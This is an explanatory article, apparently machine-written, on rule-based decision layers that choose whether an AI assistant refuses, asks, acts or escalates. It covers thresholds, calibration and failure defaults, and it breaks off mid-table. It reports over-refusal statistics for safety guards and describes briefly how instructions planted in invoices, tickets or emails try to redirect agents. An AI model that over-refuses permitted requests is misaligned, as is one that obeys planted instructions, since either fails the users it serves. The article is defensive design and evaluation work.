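# Rule-based refusal and action selection without generated text

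## What a non-generative decision layer is

An AI assistant that can act on a user's behalf, such as by cancelling an order or driving a household robot to the kitchen, must decide whether to carry out each request. Many assistants built on a large language model (a system that produces text piece by piece) have no separate component for this decision. The model simply writes a reply that either helps or refuses. A non-generative decision layer is a separate component that makes the decision without composing any text. Software first turns the request into a fixed set of checked fields. A list of written rules then selects one outcome from a closed set: refuse, ask for clarification, perform a permitted action, or hand over to a person. Any message the layer shows the user is one that somebody wrote and reviewed beforehand.

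*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) defines a decision point as a triple (A, c, δ), where A is a finite set of actions, c is the information relevant to the choice, and δ is a function that maps c to one action in A. Sun takes δ to be deterministic, so the same c always gives the same action, even if some of the numbers in c are noisy estimates. δ may be a trained model or an optimisation procedure. A rule-based decision layer is the narrower case in which people write δ as rules.

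### One request, part by part

Take an invented example, a shop assistant that applies six rules in order.

| Rule | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-harm score at least 0.5 | Send the crisis message |
| 2 | Fraud score at least 0.8 | Refuse |
| 3 | Customer not signed in | Ask the customer to sign in |
| 4 | More than one order matches | Ask which one |
| 5 | Intent "cancel" at least 0.9 and exactly one match | Cancel the order |
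| 6 | Anything else | Hand over to a person |

A signed-in customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". This raw text goes only to the guard, which is the set of classifiers, parsers and lookups that turn a request into checked fields. The classifiers return scores of 0.02 for self-harm, 0.12 for fraud and 0.96 for the intent "cancel". One lookup confirms that the customer is signed in, and another finds two orders that the message could refer to.

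These five values are the guarded observation, the fixed set of scores and features that the guard passes on. The phrase has no standard definition in the literature. The decision layer receives only these values. If the customer had added a plea or an instruction to ignore the rules, it would affect the outcome only by changing one of the five values.

The decision layer now checks the rules in order. A threshold is the score at which a rule's condition begins to hold, and 0.02 and 0.12 are well below the thresholds of rules 1 and 2. These thresholds are placeholders, and how a developer should choose them is a separate problem. Rule 3 does not apply because the customer is signed in. Rule 4 applies because two orders match. Under first match, the first rule whose condition holds decides the outcome, so the layer never checks rule 5.

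The outcome "ask which one" comes with a fixed message, a reply written and reviewed beforehand with at most a few slots filled from trusted data. The shop's message might be "Which order do you want to cancel?", followed by two order numbers from the database. When the customer picks one, the layer starts again at rule 1 with a new observation, which has a match count of one and keeps the intent score from the first message. Rule 5 now applies, and the shop cancels the order. If the intent score had been 0.7, none of the rules before the last would have applied, so the layer would have used the last rule's default action and sent the customer to a person.

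Outcomes also have a severity rank, based on how strongly they restrict the user. Permitting ranks lowest, then asking, then refusing. When the first matching rule decides the outcome, a lenient rule placed too early can keep a more severe one from applying.

Published systems are often less strict about limiting the decision layer's input to the observation. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a guard predicts a category, a severity from 1 to 3 and a confidence, and a policy uses thresholds to map them to one of four actions: refuse, redact and resume, repair and run, or pass. (Severity there grades the content, whereas in the shop example it ranks the outcome.) But the policy also takes in the content and returns a revised version of it. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, whose policy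 manager likewise receives the text along with the detectors' findings, because one of its possible actions is to mask part of the text. Under the strict definition, only the rules that choose among the actions would count as the decision layer, and the code that rewrites text would be a separate component that runs after it.

The guard may be a language model. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) uses one to score instructions to a home robot between 0 and 1 on three risks: that the instruction is ambiguous, that it mentions things absent from the robot's map, and that it contradicts the map. A deterministic gate then uses the scores to choose between execute, clarify and reject. "Go to the chair" in a flat with several chairs should lead to a question, and "Go to the piano" in a flat without one should lead to a rejection.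 The gate always makes the same decision for the same scores, but it can't guarantee that the language model will give the same instruction the same scores twice, so the system is deterministic only from the scores onward.

The separation makes it possible to locate a fault. Sun had a small model, Llama 3 8B, schedule calendar events from incomplete requests, with a fixed rule deciding whether to ask or act. When one detail was missing, the system succeeded in only 75 percent of runs. In the main failures, the estimator had correctly found that only the duration was missing, and the rule had correctly chosen to ask. The error occurred in the last step, where the model wrote its own question and asked for something it already had, such as the start time. Restricting the questions to the missing fields raised success to 100 percent, with no change to the estimator or the rule. A fixed message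 for each missing field would have prevented this fault.

### False refusals and missed violations

A decision layer can go wrong in two directions, and both only make sense relative to a policy, the operator's statement of what users may and may not have. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the policy permits. A missed violation is a request that the policy forbids and the layer lets through. Two rates go with them:

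- False-positive rate = permitted requests refused ÷ all permitted requests
- Recall = forbidden requests stopped ÷ all forbidden requests

The share of forbidden requests that a decision layer misses is one minus its recall. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026), which presents a prompt filter for the many ways people write Bangla, reports a recall of 88.5 percent on unsafe prompts, so the filter missed roughly one in nine.

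The same two rates apply to a single classifier inside the guard, with "flagged" in place of "refused". DeLuca and colleagues tested a self-harm detector on public contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models, where self-harm text was very rare. On the "context" passages of those contributions, the false-positive rate was 0.24 percent and recall was 100 percent, but precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 37.5 percent. When nearly all the text is harmless, a tiny false-positive rate can still produce more false flags than correct ones, so a low rate doesn't mean that nearly all refusals are justified.

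A false positive in the guard also does not necessarily lead to a false refusal. On InstructLab, a flag only held a contribution until a volunteer or employee on the review team had looked at it. In the shop, a fraud score of 0.85 for an honest customer does lead to a false refusal, because rule 2 turns that score into a refusal.

Hassan and Hossain also measure the whole system's over-refusal rate and attack success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe and sensitive-but-harmless prompts that the system refuses or redirects, so it corresponds to the rate of false refusals. The attack success rate is the share of unsafe prompts whose final reply contains no recognisable refusal. This is not quite the filter's rate of missed violations, since a prompt that gets past the filter goes to a language model, which may still decline it. The shop has no later step that could decline a forbidden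 request once rule 5 has fired on it.

Which error matters more depends on the setting. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants, treats a missed detection as more serious than a false alarm, because leaked data cannot be recalled, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. The filter therefore blocks the prompt on any timeout, network failure or unreadable answer. A shop would probably want a different default, because this one would refuse every customer whenever the classifier timed out.

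### Three arrangements that look alike

A user who reads "Sorry, I can't do that" cannot tell which of three quite different mechanisms produced it.

Most commonly, a language model writes its own refusal. The decision then exists only in the generated text, which varies between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. A second model labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received different labels in different runs. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no role, the labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts, though inconsistent labelling accounted for some of this. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters,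 small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

A developer can instead require the model to pick one label from a list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the action-selector pattern and compares it to an "LLM-modulated 'switch' statement." The model translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls and gets no feedback from them. Constrained decoding can enforce the list by blocking any continuation that can't lead to a listed label at each step of generation. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) found that this made every answer a valid label and gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 model-dataset combinations. Without the constraint, at least 95 percent of answers were valid in only 8 of the 24.

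A valid label can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) made small models answer in a fixed format on tasks such as arithmetic and object tracking. Well-formed answers rose from 61.5 to 100 percent while correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent, and well-formed but wrong answers rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. These tasks are harder than sorting a customer's message into a category, which may be why the two studies found opposite effects on accuracy. Both show that the list guarantees a valid output.

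In the remaining arrangement, written rules pick the label. Only this arrangement counts as a non-generative decision layer in the sense defined above. If a language model takes part, its work ends at the guard. What the model's label describes helps distinguish this arrangement from a label-picking model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a language model that emits a label from a fixed set, each label combining a verdict of safe or unsafe with a policy category. That label describes the request, so it can serve as one field of a guarded observation, alongside sign-in status and order count. PolicyGuard's model returns "block", "review" or "allow", which names the outcome, and the written rules around it only catch malfunctions. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a single rule that refuses whenever the model's label is "unsafe" is formally a decision layer even though the model has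 in effect made the decision.

Real products also mix the arrangements. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial system in which a language model translates each message into a few commands, such as "start the money-transfer task" or "set the amount to 55", and fixed logic carries them out with templated replies. Most of the commands describe what the user wants, but one calls for a clarifying question and another for a human agent. When the model issues either of these, it is choosing an outcome.

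Among recent published systems, BanglaVeilGuard comes closest to the pure form. Its classifier is a plain statistical model over letter and word patterns. The policy refuses a prompt if the estimated probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, marks it for review if the classifier's uncertainty is at least 0.45, and otherwise allows it. When the system refuses a prompt or marks it for review, it returns a fixed reply without calling the language model. Allowed prompts go to the language model, which answers freely, so the system is non-generative only when it refuses or marks for review. The shop's layer, by contrast, also takes its permitted actions from the list.

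### Where the design comes from

The rule list dates back to at least 1987, when Rivest's *Learning Decision Lists* defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), in which each f is a condition, each v is a value, and the last condition is always true. The list's value for an input x is the v paired with the first condition that x satisfies. Rivest allowed only the values 0 and 1 and wanted to learn such lists from examples. The shop has six outcomes and people wrote its rules, but they are read the same way, with rule 6 as the condition that is always true. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* contrasts this with a decision set, an unordered collection that needs some other way to settle conflicts, such as a vote. Access control in computer networks also reads rules in order. An administrator lists entries that permit or deny traffic, the first matching entry applies,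 and firewalls commonly drop traffic that matches no entry.

Customer-service chatbots applied the same idea to conversation. The maths-tutoring assistant in *Multipurpose Intelligent Process Automation via Conversational Assistant* (Moiseeva, Trautmann and colleagues, 2020) uses rules to choose the next action from what the student has supplied so far. Each action has exactly one stored utterance, and a human tutor takes over after three failed attempts to establish the type of question. The faults that tutors found were mostly in how the assistant read the input, for example when German terms were misspelled by more than two characters. *Converse* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a dialogue system whose shop assistant verifies a customer's identity before handling an order. The paper reports that the system has no way to cancel a task, so a customer who no longer wants to check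 an order is told that the email address was not recognised and then has to supply a zip code. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes this generation of systems as tightly controlled but rigid, and laborious to design and update. The system that Bocklisch and colleagues describe keeps the fixed task logic and the templates but replaces the older intent classifier with a language model.

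## What the layer is allowed to see

A rule can test only the fields that the guard supplies, so the choice of fields limits a decision layer before anyone writes a rule. The shop assistant's observation has five fields. Classifiers infer three from the customer's words: the scores for self-harm, fraud and the intent "cancel". Sign-in status is a recorded field, which a lookup reads from the shop's session data. The count of matching orders is partly recorded and partly inferred, because the orders come from the database but software has to interpret the message to tell which ones the customer could mean.

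### Inferred fields and recorded fields

Recorded fields are usually more dependable than classifier scores, mainly because the user's text can't change them. Hostile inputs can shift a classifier's score, but a customer who writes "I'm already signed in" does not alter the session data. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds a system on this difference. It separates trusted state (the user's objective, the policy and the list of approvals) from any text that an attacker could write or influence. If someone writes in a ticket that an emergency exception applies, the claim counts only if trusted state, or a check that the policy authorises, supports it.

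*OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes safety controls for groups of agents, applies the same idea to where a value came from. When an agent looks up a phone number in the user's contacts, the control software records the number and its source. It can then detect the number in an outgoing email without relying on the agent to report its source.

The correct label for a request often depends on facts outside its text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the intent behind it and C is the context, including the user's role and authorisation. A criminal and an engineer responding to a break-in may ask about the same malicious program in much the same words. A classifier that reads only T has to estimate I and C, but a lookup can at least supply the user's authorisation.

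*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. Each scenario fixes one operation, such as a refund, and changes only the evidence about permission, for example by making a delegation active in one version and revoked in another. As a control, the study included Qwen3Guard, a classifier that sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content. It allowed all 80 lawful operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, roughly as expected, because a refund isn't harmful content whoever approved it. Two of the eight systems tested judged all 160 cases correctly, so a language model can interpret permission evidence when given both the evidence and the policy.

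Even then, a program may read the record more reliably than a model. Jing and colleagues also took 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two engines that decide access by evaluating a formal policy against recorded state. Three models given the same policies and state agreed with the engines on 69.4, 84.2 and 99.1 percent of requests, and the weakest approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. The engines score perfectly by construction because their output supplies the labels. The figures measure how much accuracy a developer loses by asking a model for an answer that a program can compute.

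A suspicion score is a poor substitute for a record of what the user has permitted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested scores meant to detect when outside text has influenced an agent's action. At thresholds that flagged none of the authorised actions in the test, the scores caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one model and 18 of 48 with another. Legitimate work often depends on outside text too, so influence alone can't show whether the user allowed the action.

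Records can also be out of date or incomplete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, often with no mechanism to detect this. *Pincer* (2026) considers an authorisation system whose trusted state holds only the user's prompts and the permissions the user has granted. If a user who has given the agent broad read access types "Summarize my tax documents", nothing in that state shows where the tax documents are, so the system can't derive a rule that allows access to only those files. *Pincer* concludes that such a system has to admit other context.

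### Filling in a fixed set of predicates

For open-ended conversation there is frequently no record to consult. Whether a message asks for instructions to build a weapon is a question about the message. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, leave this inference to a language model but fix the questions in advance. Their main policy has 16 predicates, statements that are either true or false, such as "the request asks for practical help with fraud" or "the response refuses". (They describe the draft reply as well as the request, because the system checks both.)

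The process starts with a model, Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters, drafting a reply. The same model then receives the request, the draft and the description of one predicate, with the question whether the predicate is true. It doesn't write out an answer. Software reads the probabilities q_T and q_F that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word, and computes

p = q_T ÷ (q_T + q_F)

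If the model gives "True" 0.30 and "False" 0.10, the predicate gets 0.75.

A fixed program in ProbLog, a language for logic rules over uncertain facts, then recommends an action. One rule holds that the draft is an over-refusal if the request is harmless in context and the draft refuses it. For "How do I blow up a balloon?" the model gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft refuses and 0.621 that the request is harmless in context. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives about 0.54. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program recommends answering. If any rule about unsafe replies reaches the threshold, it takes priority and the program recommends refusing or rewriting. If no rule of either kind reaches the threshold, the program recommends keeping the draft.

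The program multiplies predicate scores, so two predicates at 0.7 each give 0.49, and a rule that needs both won't fire even though each looks more likely true than not. Chatterji and colleagues also warn that the scores aren't calibrated, meaning that a score read as a probability may not match how often the predicate is actually true. The scores may therefore not be useful as probabilities, even though the program's arithmetic is exact.

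They tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts, many of which only sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. They compared it with the same model without a guard, the model with the policy written into its prompt, and a version in which a second model call judges the draft and another repairs it.

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully |
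|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard wrongly refused 36 safe prompts and let through one unsafe prompt, while the judge wrongly refused 13 and let through 12. PL-Guard therefore led to 23 more false refusals and 11 fewer harmful answers. On this mix of prompts, PL-Guard is the better choice if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a false refusal, and most operators would probably say it is.

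The result is still fairly weak evidence of how fixed predicates would perform elsewhere. Chatterji and colleagues wrote the policy for XSTest, with GPT-5.5's help, and chose the 16-predicate version after comparing four versions on the same prompts. A different language model graded the replies. Under a cruder check for typical refusal phrases, PL-Guard's over-refusal rate was 34.0 percent. Only the middle stage of the system is non-generative, since Phi-3 writes the final reply after receiving the recommendation and may not follow it.

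One of its failures concerns a request for another person's official record, which XSTest labels unsafe. The model scored the harmfulness of the request at 0.060 and of the draft at 0.107. ProbLog correctly applied the rules to these bad inputs, computed a risk of 0.006 and kept the draft. The benchmark's label is debatable, since the reply directed the user to the appropriate government office. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for third-party records and for the user's authorisation. The first seems right, but if a model fills in the second from the conversation, it will contain little more than the user's claim. A lookup would be a better source wherever a record of authorisation exists.

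### Dividing observations by source

Agents that read invoices, web pages and emails between the request and the action create a further problem, because the guard's input then includes text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide everything available at the moment of decision into trusted observations K and external observations G. K contains the request, the policy and the tool definitions, which come from the user and the operator. G contains whatever the agent has read along the way and anything it wrote after reading it. They consider an action acceptable only if K permits the operation and its target, but the remaining details may come from K or G.

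Outside content can supply values that K leaves open, but it can't change the objective. Suppose a user tells an agent to settle a bill by paying account B, but the invoice names account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, because K leaves it open, but not the recipient, because the user has already set it. Santos-Grueiro's system enforces a similar division for each field of a tool call. Once trusted code has validated a file path from an error log, the path may fill the file-path field, but it can't determine which tool the agent calls.

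PROVISO is a trained controller with 17.4 million parameters and doesn't apply this condition as a rule. It marks each piece of text with its role, estimates the value of the proposed action and of an alternative (a refusal or a second plan), and selects whichever scores higher after an adjustment fixed on development data. Yan and colleagues tested it on four tasks. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100, and the last column gives the best competing defence for each row, which isn't always the same one.

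| Task | Measure | PROVISO | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting malicious add-on packages | F1 | 85.81 | 71.97 |
| Handling harmful requests | Harm and risk score (lower is better) | 0.00 | 2.65 |
| Handling harmless requests in the same test | Tasks completed | 100% | 82.5% |
| Spotting unsafe tool calls | F1 | 99.12 | 92.05 |
| Working despite instructions planted in outside text | Tasks completed under attack | 85.41% | 83.35% |
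| The same test | Attacks that succeeded | 0.28% | 0.20% |

The controller's results are strong, but they provide little evidence about the effect of dividing the input by source. When Yan and colleagues removed the role labels and retrained on the package task, F1 fell by only 0.49 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.30 to a gain of 2.91. In the test with planted instructions, the controller chooses between two complete plans, and the outside text is part of those plans instead of a separate input marked G. Some of the input for the tool-call test is summaries that a model wrote after reading trusted and outside text together.

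The comparison also favours PROVISO somewhat, because Yan and colleagues fitted it separately to each benchmark but ran the competing defences as released. They did not test attacks designed to defeat it. The case for the division therefore rests mostly on the reasoning behind it. A developer who accepts that reasoning can apply it directly in a rule-based layer, for instance by recording a field that is true only if a payment's recipient matches the one in the user's own request.

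### Requests with identical fields

The decision layer is a function of the guarded observation, so two requests with the same fields get the same outcome. Rewording or reordering the rules cannot make the layer treat them differently.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes a public classifier that checks email agents' replies for planted instructions that spread from one agent to the next. The classifier measures how closely a reply resembles the records the agent has retrieved. At its default threshold, it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including every reply that successfully completed a request to quote a record or reuse it as a template. The user had authorised the copying, but the classifier's input contained only the records and the reply. More generally, Xiao argues that identical transcripts can require different decisions under different policies, so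 a classifier that receives only the transcript cannot make the right decision in every case.

The cost is easy to work out. Call the set of requests that share the same value in every field a cell. Say that 1,000 requests fall into one cell and that the layer should refuse 30 of them. Permitting all 1,000 makes 30 errors, all missed violations. Refusing all 1,000 makes 970 errors, all false refusals. Refusing a random share p of them doesn't help, because the expected number of errors is

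30(1 − p) + 970p = 30 + 940p

which is smallest when p is zero. So 30 errors is the minimum for this cell, however clever the rules are. For a whole system, adding up the smaller of the two counts in every cell gives the fewest errors that any set of permit-or-refuse rules can make with those fields.

This treats both errors as equally bad. If a missed violation is w times as bad as a false refusal, the weighted error is 30w for permitting everything and 970 for refusing everything, so refusing everything is better once w exceeds about 32. An operator might well accept that ratio for advice on dangerous chemicals, but that seems unlikely for cancelling orders. The layer could also send all 1,000 requests to a person, who can check information outside the observation, but that means 1,000 reviews to find 30 violations.

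A new field may or may not help. Suppose it splits the cell into 100 requests, of which 28 should be refused, and 900, of which 2 should be. If the errors count equally, the best rule still permits everything, since 72 of the 100 are legitimate, and the total stays at 30. Now suppose a sharper field picks out 35 requests that include the same 28. Refusing those 35 produces 7 false refusals and permitting the other 965 leaves 2 missed violations, so the total drops to 9. (The weaker field does become useful when missed violations count for more. At w = 10, refusing its 100 requests brings the cost down from 300 to 92.)

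Schwarz's experiments show that a guard can lose information that a model's activations contain. He computed a single harm score from the internal activations of each of five language models. On broad test data, the scores separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. He then applied the same scores and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. Depending on the model, they caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. When he trained new scores on matched pairs for three of the models, they could separate the two kinds of request. The original score had left out the information needed to do this, so no rule that relied on that score alone could have recovered the distinction.

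Adding more fields helps up to a point. With 4 predicates, PL-Guard over-refused 16.4 percent of safe prompts and answered 2.0 percent of unsafe ones harmfully. With 16, those rates fell to 14.4 and 0.5 percent, and with 24 they stayed the same. But 16 yes-or-no fields allow 65,536 combinations and 24 allow nearly 17 million, so most cells will contain few past requests or none, and nobody can check them one by one. Rounding scores to a few levels reduces the number of cells, but it also merges requests that differ. Each inferred field also gives the user's text another way to affect the outcome, which is a good reason to look for a recorded field first.

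### Missing fields and failed guards

When a lookup fails or a classifier times out, software can easily replace the missing value with one that looks safe. Suppose the shop's fraud classifier is down when a signed-in customer with one open order asks to cancel it. If the guard records the missing score as zero, rule 2 doesn't fire, no other rule blocks the request, and rule 5 cancels the order. The default action of handing the request to a person is never reached. To prevent this, the guard has to report the score as unknown, and the shop needs an extra rule before rule 5 that hands the request to a person whenever the score is unknown.

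Products differ on what should happen when a check fails. The search company Algolia offers guardrails for its AI agents, in which a separate language model checks messages against the customer's list of prohibited categories. If that model times out, returns an error or hits a rate limit, the content goes through. Algolia's reason, given in documentation last modified in July 2026, is that an outage in the guardrails shouldn't disrupt the agent. Developers get an error message in the test environment, but in production the failure is silent. An operator could therefore run an agent for hours without any filtering, and the only sign would be that no messages were blocked.

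The security company Arcjet makes the opposite choice for tools, the functions through which an agent acts. According to Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, a missing or wrongly typed field makes the policy evaluation "incomplete", a separate status from a denial. Arcjet's wrappers for agent frameworks then block the tool by default, though a developer can set a wrapper to let it run. The more basic direct client instead returns "ALLOW" with an error result, so a developer who checks only for "DENY" will let the action through. A mistyped action label matches no policy and gets its own status, "not configured". The application also supplies the user's identity, so the accuracy of that recorded field depends on the application's code.

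It makes sense to choose the default separately for each action, so that a shop's product search keeps working when a classifier is down while refunds wait for a person. An off-topic question that slips past the chat filter during an outage does little harm, but a refund or a deleted file is harder to take back. For actions with side effects, Santos-Grueiro goes further and rejects any call that contains a field the policy hasn't classified.

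Withholding an action when the guard fails can also make a broken guard look strict. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a model with 9 billion parameters had to return its decision in a structured format, and the software blocked the operation if it couldn't parse the answer. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because its output was unusable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the model still let no forbidden operations through, and the number of lawful ones rose to 71. The layer should therefore record whether a rule fired on a real value or the guard failed to supply one, not just that the operation was blocked.

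## Turning scores into thresholds

The thresholds in the shop's rules, such as refusing at a fraud score of 0.8, were placeholders. A developer can instead derive thresholds from the cost of each mistake with a few lines of algebra. This works only if the score is an accurate probability, and guards' scores often aren't.

### Thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a request is forbidden, given everything the guard has observed. Suppose that permitting a forbidden request costs 100, refusing a legitimate one costs 5 and asking a question costs 1. The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios matter, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then

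- Permit: 100p
- Refuse: 5(1 − p)
- Ask: 1

The layer should permit when p is below 0.01, because the expected loss from permitting, 100p, is then less than the loss of 1 from asking. It should refuse when p is above 0.80, because the expected loss from refusing, 5(1 − p), is then less than 1. In between, it should ask. The customer with two open orders had a fraud score of 0.12. If that score is an accurate probability, the expected loss is 12 from permitting and 4.4 from refusing, so the layer should ask for some proof of identity. A score of 0.12 has no effect under the shop's rules, which makes sense only if the loss from a fraudulent cancellation is less than about 8 on this scale.

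The calculation assumes that the answer to one question shows whether the request is forbidden, so the layer then decides correctly. If some users give false answers, the expected loss from asking rises above 1 and the middle band shrinks.

If M is the loss from a missed violation, F the loss from a false refusal and a the loss from asking a question, the layer should permit a request when the probability of a violation is below a ÷ M and refuse it when the probability is above 1 − a ÷ F. Doubling a moves the thresholds to 0.02 and 0.60. Once a exceeds MF ÷ (M + F), here about 4.8, asking is never worthwhile, and the only threshold is F ÷ (M + F), or about 0.048. A layer that can't ask would therefore refuse requests that are 95 percent likely to be legitimate. The same formulas apply to handing a request over to a person, with the loss from a review in place of a.

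The single-threshold formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a published threshold how bad one error is assumed to be relative to the other. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. BanglaVeilGuard, the Bangla prompt filter, refuses at 0.43. If its probabilities are accurate, and we ignore its separate review rule, that threshold implies that a missed violation is only about 1.3 times as bad as a false refusal.

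This way of setting thresholds comes from research on the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to choose a class. Rejecting in this sense corresponds to asking, not to refusing the user. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the two-class version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier abstains whenever p lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining. That band is symmetric because both errors have a cost of 1. The shop's band runs from 0.01 to 0.80 because its errors have very different costs.

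Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the upper threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The shop's score therefore has to be accurate near 0.01 and 0.80, and errors elsewhere are harmless unless they move a request across a threshold.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Another option is to choose the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest total cost on labelled data. This requires labelled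 requests that resemble live traffic, with enough forbidden ones to measure the errors on them.

### Calibration and ranking

If a guard's scores are calibrated, 30 percent of the requests scored at 0.3 really are forbidden. The usual measure of how far a guard falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own verdict, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

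ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a guard's 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 800 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90 percent of them are correct. The second has 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70, and 60 percent of them are correct. The guard's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

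A low ECE is weak evidence about any one threshold because ECE is an average. If a guard gives a score of 0.001 to a large group of requests, 2 percent of which are forbidden, the gap is only 1.9 percentage points. But permitting these requests has an average loss of 2, while asking would have a loss of 1. Checking a threshold as low as 0.01 also requires a lot of data. If reviewers label 300 requests from below the threshold and find no violations, they can only just be 95 percent confident that the true rate is under 1 percent.

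A guard can rank requests well even if its scores aren't accurate probabilities, because good ranking only requires that forbidden requests tend to score higher than legitimate ones. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 0.09 into 0.0081, so the layer would then permit a request with an expected loss of 9.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured both properties for a range of guards. In the table, AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises ranking across all thresholds. F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. Both are averages over six benchmarks. The last column gives accuracy on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. All figures are out of 100.

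| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE (lower is better) | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 13.84 | 80.21 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 10.91 | 77.03 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 8.75 | 87.92 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 9.51 | 94.80 |

Of these four, Qwen3Guard has the best ranking score but comes third at the fixed threshold. The difference is larger on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where it beats LLaDA-Guard by 5 points on ranking but loses by almost 9 on F1. Another threshold would probably have suited it better, but a developer needs labelled data to find one.

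LLaDA-Guard is the guard that Lek and colleagues built. Most guards predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can restore them when the text carries each label. Its score is

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

and a standard function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), turns s into a probability. This last step assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If a text is nine times as likely under "unsafe", the guard reports 0.9. But if only 1 percent of an operator's requests are forbidden, the correct probability is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.99), or about 0.083. Under the costs above, the layer should ask about that request, and a threshold applied to the reported 0.9 would refuse it. Good calibration on a benchmark with many unsafe prompts therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on ordinary traffic.

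Lek and colleagues also found that Qwen3Guard gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90 percent confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. When they revealed prompts to the guards a little at a time, the conventional guards often became nearly certain at a single phrase, such as "credit card details". Confident errors are especially bad for a layer with a middle band. A forbidden request that scores 0.40 triggers a question, and the answer may still show that the request is forbidden, but the layer permits a request that scores 0.005 without this check.

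A developer can often improve calibration afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one constant fitted on labelled data. With a constant of 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. This can correct general overconfidence, but it preserves the order of the scores, so a forbidden request that scored below most legitimate ones will still score below them.

### Changes of model and format

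Each model uses the scale differently, so a threshold chosen for one can fail on another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a short hint. At each pause, a small gate model produces a score, and the assistant speaks if the score reaches a threshold. The gate is unrelated to safety, but setting its threshold poses the same problem. For each of six gate models, Talukder and Haque found the threshold that would limit false alarms to 2 percent of the pauses that needed no hint.

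| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Recall at that threshold | AUPRC | ECE |
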